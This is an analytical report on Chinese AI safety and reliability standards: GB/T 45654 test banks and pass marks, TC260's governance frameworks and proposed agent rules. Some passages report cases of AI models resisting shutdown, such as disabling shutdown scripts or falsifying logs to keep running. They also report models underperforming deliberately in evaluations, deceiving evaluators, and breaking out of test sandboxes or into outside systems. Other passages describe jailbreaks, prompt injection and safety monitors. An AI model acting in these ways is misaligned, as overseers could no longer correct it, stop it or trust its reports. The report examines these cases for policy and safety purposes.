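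Neither figure measures how often the system will fail in use, because some disturbances are much more common than others. Software engineers account for this with an operational profile, a description of the situations a system will meet and how often. If a network makes errors on 0.1 percent of images in clear weather and 10 percent in fog, a test set that is half fog gives an error rate of about 5 percent. On a route with fog one percent of the time, the true rate is about 0.2 percent. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), which did not come from these Chinese institutes, combined operational profiles with robustness measurement for neural networks. The CICC standard includes statistical checks on whether a data set matches the intended distribution, but no formula for weighting the robustness results by how often each disturbance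 occurs.

The standard also describes 18 test techniques. In one, engineers turn the highest-scoring entries in a failure mode and effects analysis into test cases. If a failure rarely happens by itself, they cause it, for instance by cutting a communication link or making a sensor drift. In other techniques, testers deliberately damage the model by deleting a layer, adding noise to its weights or disturbing its internal connections, then record how far its performance falls. For critical tasks, the standard requires redundancy, such as two networks of different design that vote on the answer.

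The document has serious weaknesses as a basis for approving a product. It gives many formulas but leaves the pass marks to its users. Some of the formulas are wrong or do not measure what they are supposed to measure. The formula for data accuracy is the variance, which measures how widely values scatter around their own average, so a thermometer that always reads ten degrees too high would score well in a room at constant temperature. The formula for recall in search results divides by the number of results shown instead of the number of relevant items that exist. An experienced tester would spot these errors, but two laboratories that followed the standard could still reach different verdicts on the same system.

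The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association has drafted a standard for one of the same measures, *Testing and Evaluation of Mean Time Between Failures for Humanoid Robots* (2025). How long a robot works between failures is useful information for a factory that wants to buy one, but it is not a measure of safety.

### Functional safety for AI

Many of the same people drafted a second document, CICC's *Technical requirements for functional safety of complex intelligent systems* (2025). CICC published it on 20 November 2025, the same day as its *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems* (2025). Together with the reliability standard, the two documents apply three of the discipline's "six characteristics" (reliability, safety and testability) to AI.

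For hardware, the functional safety standard uses familiar quantities such as the rate of dangerous failures per hour. It also includes a measure of how well a system detects latent faults, which do no harm until something else fails. For example, a heater's backup cut-out can break without the owner noticing until the thermostat sticks.

For the AI itself, the drafters recommend a safety monitor, a separate program simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that it works correctly. The monitor checks each of the AI's outputs against fixed safety limits. If an output would cross a limit, the monitor blocks it and switches to a cautious fallback, such as stopping a vehicle. Engineers then do not need to understand everything inside the neural network, as long as they can write down the limits in advance.

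Testers can count how many times an AI system breaks its safety rules per hour or per kilometre. If a person is supposed to take over in an emergency, testers also measure the time from the system's request to the person's first steady, effective action. The standard also calls for a safety case, which the operator must update with accident reports and new data for as long as the system runs.

Unlike the reliability standard, this one deals directly with large language models. It treats their safety as preventing informational, psychological and social harm, and lists invented facts, harmful content, leaked private data and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) as typical failures. The chapter on testing systems that handle information therefore relies on different methods, namely red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, and automated benchmarks. Red-teamers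 can write prompts by hand, have another language model generate them, or search for them mathematically.

AI developers already used all these methods. The standard's example benchmarks are TruthfulQA for truthfulness, ToxiGen for toxic content and BBQ for social bias. They date from 2021 and 2022, so they are of little use for assessing the most capable models of 2026. The reliability engineers mainly added the framework around the tests, which consists of hazard analysis at the start, repeat testing after every update, and a safety case that combines the evidence.

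### Studies of particular systems

The studies of particular AI systems are narrower than the standards. Li, Zhang and colleagues, at the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, studied how AI vision holds up under vibration. They proposed measuring the effect with the Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two curves or distributions are. Reliability laboratories have always run similar experiments, subjecting a device to a physical stress and recording what changes, but here the device can keep running while its accuracy falls.

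Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Autonomous Ability Evaluation Method for Intelligent Decision System Based on Machine Learning* that nobody has a complete way to evaluate the reliability of AI decision systems, including those on aircraft. They propose a reliability model and a method for judging how far to trust such a system.

CEPREI's work is the closest to the models in public use. In *Research on large model security risk assessment system based on business scenarios*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that existing research looks at computing power, algorithms, data and content separately and pays too little attention to the business in which a model works. They therefore describe each model by its security capabilities, the kinds of data it handles (such as text or images), and its role in the business, including what it interacts with. Assessors then list the business's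 assets, identify and analyse the risks to them, and calculate a rating.

The same error can have very different consequences depending on the model's role. A wrong answer about switching off a power line wastes a student's time in a training course, but it could cut off a town's electricity if a control-room operator acted on it. Wei and colleagues tried their method on a model that answers questions about power dispatch, the job of balancing and routing electricity across a grid. Two of the team work for power companies or their research institutes. Wei and colleagues conclude that the trial confirmed the method as comprehensive, accurate and feasible, but their summary gives no error rates or comparison with another method. The trial is better evidence that CEPREI's engineers now assess language models than that their ratings predict incidents.

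### Language models and frontier risk

Language models are a small part of this work, and frontier risk is almost absent from it.

| Work | What it assesses | Language models | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICC, reliability | AI systems in open, uncertain environments | No specific tests | None |
| CICC, functional safety | AI systems, including generative models | Invented facts, harmful content, jailbreaks, privacy | Malicious use in general terms, with no test for catastrophic misuse |
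| Wei and colleagues | A question-answering model for power dispatch | Prompt injection, invented facts, poisoned data | Not among the risks they highlight |
| Li and colleagues | AI vision under vibration | None | None |

The gap is clearest in the functional safety standard, because it had an obvious place to cover frontier risk. The standard lists "value alignment" and the controllability of output among the main challenges of generative models and calls for red teams to look for potential misuse, but its metrics and test methods do not cover whether a model could help build a biological weapon, deceive its testers, copy itself or resist being switched off. The reliability standard's performance measures are for classifying, predicting, grouping and ranking, so none is designed to assess the quality or danger of a long written answer.

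Published work is an incomplete record because CEPREI and the China Software Testing Center do contract tests that never appear in a journal, and defence institutes keep much of their work secret. Some of that work could concern highly capable models. Still, these engineers use the public standards to set out what they think a reliable or safe AI system needs, and the system they have in mind is a machine with a defined job, such as recognising obstacles or controlling a vehicle.

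On generative AI, the reliability engineers are building on existing rules from TC260, the cybersecurity committee. The functional safety standard lists GB/T 45654, TC260's standard for generative AI services, as a normative reference, which means that users need GB/T 45654 to apply the functional safety standard.

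## What must a generative AI service or agent pass in China?

A company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China normally needs a filing number from the CAC. The main tests for getting one are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T standards are formally only recommended, but this one's introduction says that it supports filing. Most of its figures come from its predecessor, TC260-003, published in English as TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

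CESI and CNCERT head the lists of drafting organisations for both documents. Several companies that have to meet the requirements also helped to write them, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and, for the national standard, DeepSeek. Beihang University is on both lists, but its department isn't given. CEPREI is not listed in either document.

### Training data

The company first checks a random sample from each source, such as a website or an open dataset, before collecting any data. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company may not collect from that source. After collecting the data, it repeats the check with the same limit. It also needs several sources for each language and each type of data. If it has to use foreign data, it must combine foreign and domestic sources "reasonably", which the standard does not define.

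Next, the company filters all the data with methods such as keywords, classification models (programs that sort content into categories) and human spot checks. For the assessment, people check at least 4,000 random items from each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be acceptable. TC260-003 required 4,000 items from the whole training set, so a company whose model learns from both text and images now has to check twice as many by hand.

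A limit of 4 percent would still allow 40 million documents with prohibited material in a training set of a billion. The sample is also too small to find rare hazards reliably. If one document in 100,000 explained how to make a nerve agent, a sample of 4,000 would have only about a 4 percent chance of including one.

The company must also have the right to use the data. It has to comply with open-source licences, respect websites' refusal of automated collection, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. It must train and test its annotators, the people who label data for the model to learn from, and nobody may both label and review data in the same task. In the introduction to its translation, CSET questions whether anyone can enforce the stricter requirements when Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

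### The 31 risks and the question banks

An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. The company has to write test questions for every one of them.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
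| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, privacy, reputation | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or automatic control | 20 |

The first four groups make up the "illegal and unhealthy" information in the data checks. The last group is the closest to reliability engineering because it covers systems that do their job badly. Biological and chemical weapons are not on the list. A tester could ask about them under terrorism or harm to health, but a company can meet every minimum without doing so.

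The company builds three banks of questions, which together cover every language and type of content the service offers:

- at least 2,000 questions to test the content of answers, covering all 31 risks
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two groups
- at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health

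The company updates all three banks at least once a month. In the first bank, the minimums for each risk add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can choose which risks the other 870 cover. It also keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week.

### Sample sizes and pass marks

The assessor draws questions at random from the banks and puts them to the model.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
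|---|---|---|
| Content of answers, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90 percent show none of the 31 risks |
| Content of answers, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 90 percent show none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5 percent |

A model could pass the other tests by refusing every question, since it would then produce almost no prohibited content. Such a model would fail the last test because it would also refuse harmless questions, such as when the Ming dynasty began.

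The 90 percent mark applies to the model's output before other software filters it. If the company's filters work well, users may see fewer bad answers than the test result suggests.

Only the 90 percent mark is in the main text of GB/T 45654. The sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix provided "for reference". TC260-003 required them, so the national standard is formally weaker on this point even though the numbers are the same.

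A bigger weakness is that each company writes its own questions. The standard does not specify how difficult they should be, so two companies that both score 93 percent may have used tests of very different difficulty. It also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, but does not require new questions for the final assessment, so a model could score well because it was improved using the same questions.

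### What a pass shows statistically

A model that answers 1,000 questions passes even if people find a problem in 100 of the answers. If the questions were an independent random sample from a very large bank, that model's true failure rate on such questions would probably lie between 8 and 12 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval). A model with a true rate of 11 percent, which is too high, would pass about one time in six.

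A perfect score would leave some doubt too, because a rare failure may not occur in 1,000 tries. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 correct answers in a row, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent. After 300 correct refusals in a row, it is 1 percent.

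For a function that acts on demand, the same rule gives the number of trials needed to support each safety integrity level in IEC 61508, the functional safety standard.

| Level | Highest permitted chance of dangerous failure | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

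A perfect score on 1,000 questions would therefore meet the failure rate for SIL 2. A score of exactly 90 percent would not meet even the rate for SIL 1, because the upper bound on the failure rate would be nearly 12 percent. But these rates aren't directly comparable, because IEC 61508 counts dangerous failures, while GB/T 45654 counts an insulting joke the same as harmful medical advice. IEC 61508 also requires a disciplined design process, so a chatbot could not qualify for a safety integrity level on test results alone.

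The calculation assumes independent trials, but test questions often are not independent. A service may pass or fail all fifty versions of the same question about age discrimination, in which case they provide little more information than one. The result also applies only to questions like those in the bank, and ordinary users ask about other things.

A perfect score on 1,000 questions can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3 percent, and at that rate an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. That may not matter much if the attacker gets an insulting joke, but one success could be enough if they want instructions for making a weapon.

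### The missing passage on long-term risks

The advice on long-term risks in TC260-003 covered weapons, malware and AI that might modify itself. TC260 left this advice out of the first draft of the national standard, and none of it is in the final standard.

Dropping the passage had limited practical effect because it had no tests attached. It was in chapter 4, and a company assessing itself under TC260-003 had to report only on chapters 5 to 8.

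In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) conclude that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. They recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risk and require developers to adopt frontier safety policies. In these policies, developers commit in advance to precautions that apply once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

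The numerical thresholds in GB/T 45654 measure how often a model gives a prohibited answer, not what it can do. A model that refused every question about viruses might still contain the information needed to make one more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far in regarding the thresholds as a sign that regulators are willing to set standards based on capability. The thresholds do show that Chinese regulators are comfortable with numerical pass marks, which tests of dangerous capabilities would also need.

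TC260 also dropped two requirements between the two documents. One was that a company building on another company's model must choose one already filed with the regulator, and the other was to assess whether supplies of chips and software are secure. TC260 added regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and rules for models that run on a phone or other device, where the company can't watch every answer. These models need a built-in safety module that checks content and keeps logs even without an internet connection.

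### From test results to a filing number

The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide to filing for local companies, describes the procedure:

1. The company notifies the provincial cyberspace office and receives a form.
2. It assesses its own service and prepares the documents and test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and carries out its own safety tests. If the service fails, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
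4. The CAC reviews the documents again and makes its own technical assessment. It then either issues a filing number or sends the company back to the beginning.

The company submits its assessment report, annotator rules, blocked keywords and test questions. It also supplies test accounts with and without its additional content filters, so officials can see how much of the safety comes from the model and how much from the filters. The officials' own tests make it harder for a company to pass with easy questions, but the guide doesn't give their sample sizes or pass marks.

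TC260-003 explains how to write the assessment report. For each provision, the company states whether it conforms, does not conform or the provision does not apply, and gives evidence or reasons. The company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. If it does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts must sign the report.

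A company that uses a different method from the one in TC260-003 can explain the method and prove that it is equally safe. This part of the procedure most resembles a safety case, because the company has to argue for its own solution. Most of the rest is a checklist. The national standard keeps the checklist but leaves out the rules on signatures and alternative methods.

Apps that simply call a filed model through a programming interface follow a lighter procedure called registration. A local office handles it, and the company does not have to submit a safety assessment report.

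By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Registrations more than doubled in ten months. The administration's notice counts only services that succeeded, so it does not show how many failed or gave up.

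The 133 services that completed filing in September and October included three that run on phones and one designed for human-like interaction. Since 15 July 2026, services that offer continuous emotional interaction have also had to follow separate regulations. These ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for users under 14, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

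Registration may leave a gap for agents. A developer could connect a filed model to a user's email, files and bank account, and register the result without a new safety assessment. The model would already have passed safety tests, but those tests covered only the text and images it generated, not what it might do with that access.

### OpenClaw

The agent OpenClaw brought this problem to officials' attention in early 2026. On 5 February, MIIT warned through its vulnerability database of "relatively high security risks" in some versions. CNCERT issued a warning in mid-March. About a week later, the Ministry of State Security published the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a play on the program's name, warning that OpenClaw could spread misinformation.

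The warnings reached the general public. Concordia AI reports that the manual's title drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and that WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily article on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times.

CNCERT then wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. TC260 released a draft practice guide on choosing a cloud provider and on installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw. Advice on removal is useful because an agent may have passwords and access rights that the user forgets to cancel. The guide was still a draft in spring 2026 and, like TC260's other practice guides, would only be advisory.

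The AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry body, focused on the cloud companies that host OpenClaw for their customers. It collected good practices from them and ran security tests. This is efficient because one provider can change the settings for thousands of users at once, but it does not reach people who run the program on their own computers.

Officials responded to OpenClaw within weeks, mostly with warnings and advice, but many people had already installed it by then. A mandatory standard would let them set requirements before the next such program is released.

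### The proposed mandatory standard for agents

The CAC has proposed that standard, and WG9 discussed it at its first meeting, in March 2026. According to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), it would cover an agent from design to daily operation, whether the agent runs in the cloud or on a phone, computer or watch. Manufacturers, developers and operators would have duties under it. The table shows how the main requirements would apply to an imaginary agent that pays a company's bills.

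| Requirement | What it could mean for the bill-paying agent |
|---|---|
| Identity | The bank can tell that an agent, and which one, is making a payment |
| Permissions | The agent can read invoices but not staff medical records |
| Use of tools | It can use the payment system but cannot install new software |
| Data | It collects only the details it needs to pay a bill |
| Human intervention | A person approves any unusually large payment |
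| Protection of inputs and outputs | A hidden instruction in an invoice cannot redirect the money |
| Logs and monitoring | The company can reconstruct every payment afterwards |
| Blocking and emergency shutdown | The system stops the agent if it starts paying the same bill repeatedly |

Several of these would be familiar to a functional safety engineer. The emergency shutdown, for example, resembles the cut-out on an electric heater, and the engineer would ask how often a cut-out may fail when needed and how quickly it must act. SESEC's description gives no such figures for agents. Without them, a company could install a shutdown function that works only most of the time and argue that it had met the requirement.

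Shutdown and logging also work only if the agent can't interfere with them. AI Safety in China summarises an experiment by researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, which is leading work on the draft standard. The researchers gave agents tasks they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten leading models tested misbehaved in more than 65 percent of cases. When an agent had reason to expect a shutdown, it might falsify its logs and hide errors to keep running. These results are a good reason to keep the log and the off switch where the agent can't change them, although the tasks were deliberately extreme and the 65 percent figure does not predict how often ordinary agents misbehave.

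Opponents argue that a mandatory standard is premature, partly because nobody has clearly defined an agent. SESEC describes the scope as covering any agent application that can use system or local tools to carry out a user's request. A broad reading might include both a voice assistant that sets an alarm and an agent that trades shares. Requiring the same approvals and logs for both would make the voice assistant needlessly expensive.

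The objection that the technology is immature is more convincing for detailed rules on how agents call tools, which could go out of date within months, than for requiring a log and a way to stop the agent. Those two needs are much less likely to change, so TC260 could make them binding first and leave the technical details to recommended standards. The standard was still a draft when WG9 discussed it again in July 2026.

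In spring 2026, TC260's data security group was also considering a proposal for a separate standard on how agents handle data. The standard would require checks while the agent is running, for example when it calls a tool or stores something in its long-term memory. Restrictions on the original data would also apply to summaries of it, so an agent barred from sharing a medical record could not share a summary of the record either. Two people would have to approve some high-impact operations, such as those involving critical infrastructure.

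### TC260's report on agents

TC260 has also published a 90-page report on agent safety and security, which sets out a longer programme of work. It divides an agent's abilities into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats along with countermeasures. This approach is similar to failure mode and effects analysis, with abilities in place of components.

According to AI Safety in China, the report concentrates on near-term problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. AI Safety in China interprets these recommendations as a sign of some concern about loss of human control. But they would also make sense as protection against ordinary mistakes, so they are weak evidence of what TC260 thinks about frontier risk.

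The report is not binding, but it proposes eight new standards and prioritizes six of them for the next one to two years. They include standards for testing agents, connecting them to one another, managing groups of agents that work together and classifying agent applications by security level. The first on the list is a general security framework, for which TC260 was already drafting a national standard in spring 2026. The planned testing standard could serve the same purpose for agents as the question banks do for chatbots. It will have to specify how to score a sequence of actions that may have a harmful result even when each step looks harmless.

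## How do TC260's frameworks treat loss of control and catastrophic misuse?

TC260's report on agents mostly covers problems that companies already have. The committee's AI Safety Governance Framework goes further and discusses AI that escapes human control and AI that helps people build weapons. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024, during China's national cybersecurity week. Companies don't have to follow any of the three versions, and analysts disagree about whether the framework only states expert opinion or is an early sign of future rules.

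### Versions 1.0 and 2.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government's proposal for international AI governance. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) summarises the framework's loss-of-control scenario, in which future AI obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. TC260 could not rule this out. Including self-awareness made the risk look more remote than necessary, because a program can copy itself to another server without being self-aware, and testers can check for such copying.

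In Version 1.0, TC260 also warned that AI could help malicious people obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Geopolitechs calls the first version a "declaration" and the second an "instruction manual".

In version 2.0 of its framework, released on 15 September 2025, TC260 now described a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which an AI system might gather resources, replicate and seek power. It also added preventing loss of control to the framework's governing principles. The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked this principle to threats to human survival and to a scenario of "AI breaking loose".

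The countermeasures also became more specific. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe an appendix in which TC260 says people should keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system. For "extreme situations", it suggests circuit breakers, which cut a system off automatically, and "one-click control". Developers would still have to decide which situations count as extreme and who may use the one-click control.

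In version 2.0 of its framework, TC260 warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". The wording is confusing because "loss of control" here refers to misuse by people, not to an AI system that nobody can stop. TC260 feared that terrorists could get the knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. One of its countermeasures was to keep sensitive material about these weapons out of the training data. That would limit what a model learns in training, but it would not stop the model from retrieving the same material from a database or website.

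### How version 3.0 is organised

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* came out in Chinese and English on 14 September 2026. It keeps the three risk categories from the earlier versions.

| Category | Source of the risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data or computing equipment | Invented facts, poisoned training data, models that deceive evaluators |
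| Application | Mistakes, misuse or attacks when people put AI to work | Stolen agent passwords, robots that injure people, automated cyberattacks |
| Derivative | Effects of AI on society, the environment, culture and ethics | Disruption of social structures, escape from human control |

Each category has its own section on technical countermeasures. A separate chapter covers measures for governments and industry, such as better laws, more capacity for safety work and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision. The framework then advises model developers, application builders, operators and users. The appendices cover risk grading, agents and the principles of trustworthy AI.

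TC260 lists 17 inherent risks of different kinds. One is weak robustness, which would interest any reliability engineer. Another is that foreign governments might use export controls to cut off China's supply of chips and software. A chip shortage can stop an AI service, but it has nothing to do with whether the service harms anyone.

Agents and "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act physically, now have their own headings among the application risks. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains the change in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), saying that people's actions moved from the real world into cyberspace in the internet era, while agents now act from cyberspace on the real world.

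The robot risks overlap most with classical engineering. TC260 describes warehouses and vehicle fleets in which one machine's fault spreads until the whole system stops, which Wang would call a coupled failure. It also includes causes that a hardware engineer would not usually consider, such as group behaviour that nobody designed and malicious machines that infiltrate the group.

### Models that deceive evaluators or resist shutdown

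In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 described loss of control as a possible future consequence of AI. By version 3.0, it also listed some loss-of-control behaviours among the present flaws of models, alongside invented facts. Under the heading of behaviour that departs from expectations, it warns that a model trying to complete a task may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safety protections. The model may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

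A box in the text gives three examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports:

- models that received a shutdown command and kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script
- models that noticed they were in an evaluation and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result
- models that broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to improve their test scores

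TC260 names no models or companies, so a reader of the box cannot tell which countries' models were involved. The third example fits the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The Straits Times also reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the barriers of a British government test environment in August, so the problem is not limited to American models.

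According to TC260, this behaviour makes a model harder to control and interrupt, and its safety evaluations harder to trust. The evaluation problem also affects TC260's own standards, because a model that recognised the refusal test in GB/T 45654 could behave differently with users.

Dividing loss of control between two categories has a practical drawback. A model that disables its shutdown script counts as an inherent risk and complete escape from human control counts as a derivative one, but an engineer would want to treat the first as a warning of the second. Derivative risks also get the shortest set of technical countermeasures, about one page of the Chinese text compared with about three for application risks.

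### Self-improvement

In the framework's preface, TC260 writes that AI is already showing signs of accelerating its own progress, as models learn, optimise themselves and improve recursively. It says that whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed what people can foresee and control "needs attention and vigilance" (in translation). A year earlier, the committee had described a leap in intelligence as possible, and it now describes the start of a process that could lead to one.

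"Attention and vigilance" is still a weak response to such a claim. The framework's fifth principle goes somewhat further by calling for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". It does not say who should put these measures in place or by when.

Much of this wording came from the top of the government. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for the same four things, in the same order, in a speech quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). That paper is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against the development of superhuman AI. Xi's support makes it safer for officials to work on loss of control, but it also makes the principle poor evidence of what TC260's experts would have written by themselves.

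### Cyberattacks by people and by agents

TC260 separates two kinds of AI cyberattack. In the first, a person with little skill describes an attack in ordinary language and AI carries it out. In the second, attackers might build and spread weapons that operate on their own. Defences that look for known patterns may then fail, because AI can keep changing its methods. TC260 adds that uneven progress in AI could upset the balance of security between those who have the best tools and those who don't.

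In the second kind, an agent with a legitimate task crosses a boundary, forms the intention to attack and carries out the attack without anyone ordering it. For example, if a company asks an agent to collect prices from a supplier's password-protected website, the agent might search for a vulnerability and break in. TC260 says that in severe cases, such behaviour could cause large-scale cyber incidents without warning.

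TC260 says loss of control has become possible because models are better at reasoning about code and planning over long periods, and developers have given agents access to networks, programs and files. If the model's own restraint, its isolation and the monitoring of its actions are all too weak, the model can act directly on a strange line of reasoning. These three safeguards protect much less if a single flaw can defeat them all.

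This is the most concrete treatment of frontier risk in version 3.0. TC260 is a cybersecurity committee, which may help because its members know how to investigate intrusions by people or programs.

### Biological and chemical misuse

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that TC260 acknowledged the risks of weapons of mass destruction and loss of control and called for consensus-based guidelines on catastrophic risks. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, writes that the CAC's latest framework recognises both loss of control and biological risks from AI.

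In version 3.0, a year after version 2.0, TC260 still calls for active study of such guidelines. To know how much help with a pathogen is too much, a developer would need a threshold and a test, which a general call for consensus does not provide.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are a delicate subject for TC260 because Chinese companies release many of the best ones. Sheehan and Singer regard version 2.0 of its framework as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these models' risks. TC260 warned that a defect in one model could spread to every product other companies build on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer found its countermeasure unsatisfying because it amounted to assessing more thoroughly how flaws spread.

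In version 3.0, TC260 compares closed and open-weight models. The maker of a closed model designs its safety mechanisms alone, so outsiders can hardly audit them and users can't adjust them. Anyone can weaken or remove the safety mechanisms of an open-weight model, and the maker cannot repair every copy afterwards.

Both criticisms are fair, but the consequences differ. If a closed model is found to give dangerous advice on toxins, its maker can change it for every user the same day, whereas people who have already downloaded an open model can keep the old version. Defenders also benefit from access to open models. According to The Straits Times, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to investigate the July break-in after more restricted American models proved less useful.

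A television interview with Wen, published in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), indicates that TC260 has become stricter about open-source models. The interviewer notes that version 3.0 draws red lines around downloading and using them. These limits could guide a bank or a hospital, but they are unlikely to deter a criminal, who would be affected only if the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities before release and withheld it when necessary.

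### What TC260 asks of developers

Much of the practical advice to developers dates from version 2.0, which contained more than 30 measures for the stages of an AI system's life. Geopolitechs lists several that would be sensible for any software company, including being able to return to an earlier version of a model, checking outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment, and keeping logs once the system is running.

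Officials told China Central Television that under version 3.0 of the framework, companies should build safety into each step from design to withdrawal. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, described three layers of checking: the company assesses itself, a third party verifies the result, and the regulator makes spot checks. Tests should change as the technology does and continue throughout a system's life.

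In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, admitted that some of these tests are missing and said that China urgently needs regular, professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Three layers of checking add little if they all rely on the same inadequate test. For example, a model that hides its abilities from the company's evaluators could also hide them from the regulator's.

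The Straits Times observes that Chinese standards allow developers to commission third-party assessments, but that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure the American developer Anthropic has advocated. An assessor who sees only the finished model would have difficulty finding out whether it had misbehaved during training.

### Grading risk in five levels

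TC260 wants the strength of safety measures to match the size of the risk. It judges risk by three factors, introduced in version 2.0 of its framework and kept in version 3.0: where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. An assistant that suggests recipes and one that recommends drug doses might run on the same model but would need different precautions.

On 15 July 2026, TC260's secretariat released a draft national standard that turns this idea into a method for developers and operators. China Briefing describes how it works. The grader first classifies the application in three ways:

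- its setting, such as finance, health care or education
- its task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously
- its capability and degree of autonomy

The grader then considers how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be. An appendix lists possible risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and ethics. The five risk levels, from lowest to highest, are "low", "general", "relatively serious", "major" and "especially major". The application gets the highest level that any of its risks reaches. Scale is no longer one of the three headings, so it would have to count as part of severity, because a fault that reaches more people does more harm.

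China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027, 14 months after publication, and interprets the long period as a sign that TC260 expects many comments. The year is probably a mistake, because 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the publication date of 15 July 2026 and would be a much more ordinary deadline.

In an invented example, an AI agent controls chlorine levels in the drinking water of a city of two million people. It reads the sensors, plans several hours ahead and adjusts the pumps without human approval. Its setting is a public utility, its task is autonomous control, and it has considerable autonomy. A grader might rate its risks as follows.

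| Domain | Possible harm | Probability | Severity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical world | The wrong dose makes thousands of people ill | Low | Extreme | Especially major |
| Cyber systems | An attacker uses the agent to enter the control network | Low | High | Major |
| Cognition | Staff stop checking the water and lose their skills | High | Moderate | Relatively serious |
| Information | The agent publishes a wrong water-quality report | Moderate | Limited | General |
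| Ethics | The agent responds more slowly to complaints from some districts | Low | Limited | Low |

The highest-level rule sets the agent's overall level at "especially major". Averaging the five ratings would give only "relatively serious", because the four milder risks would offset the grave one.

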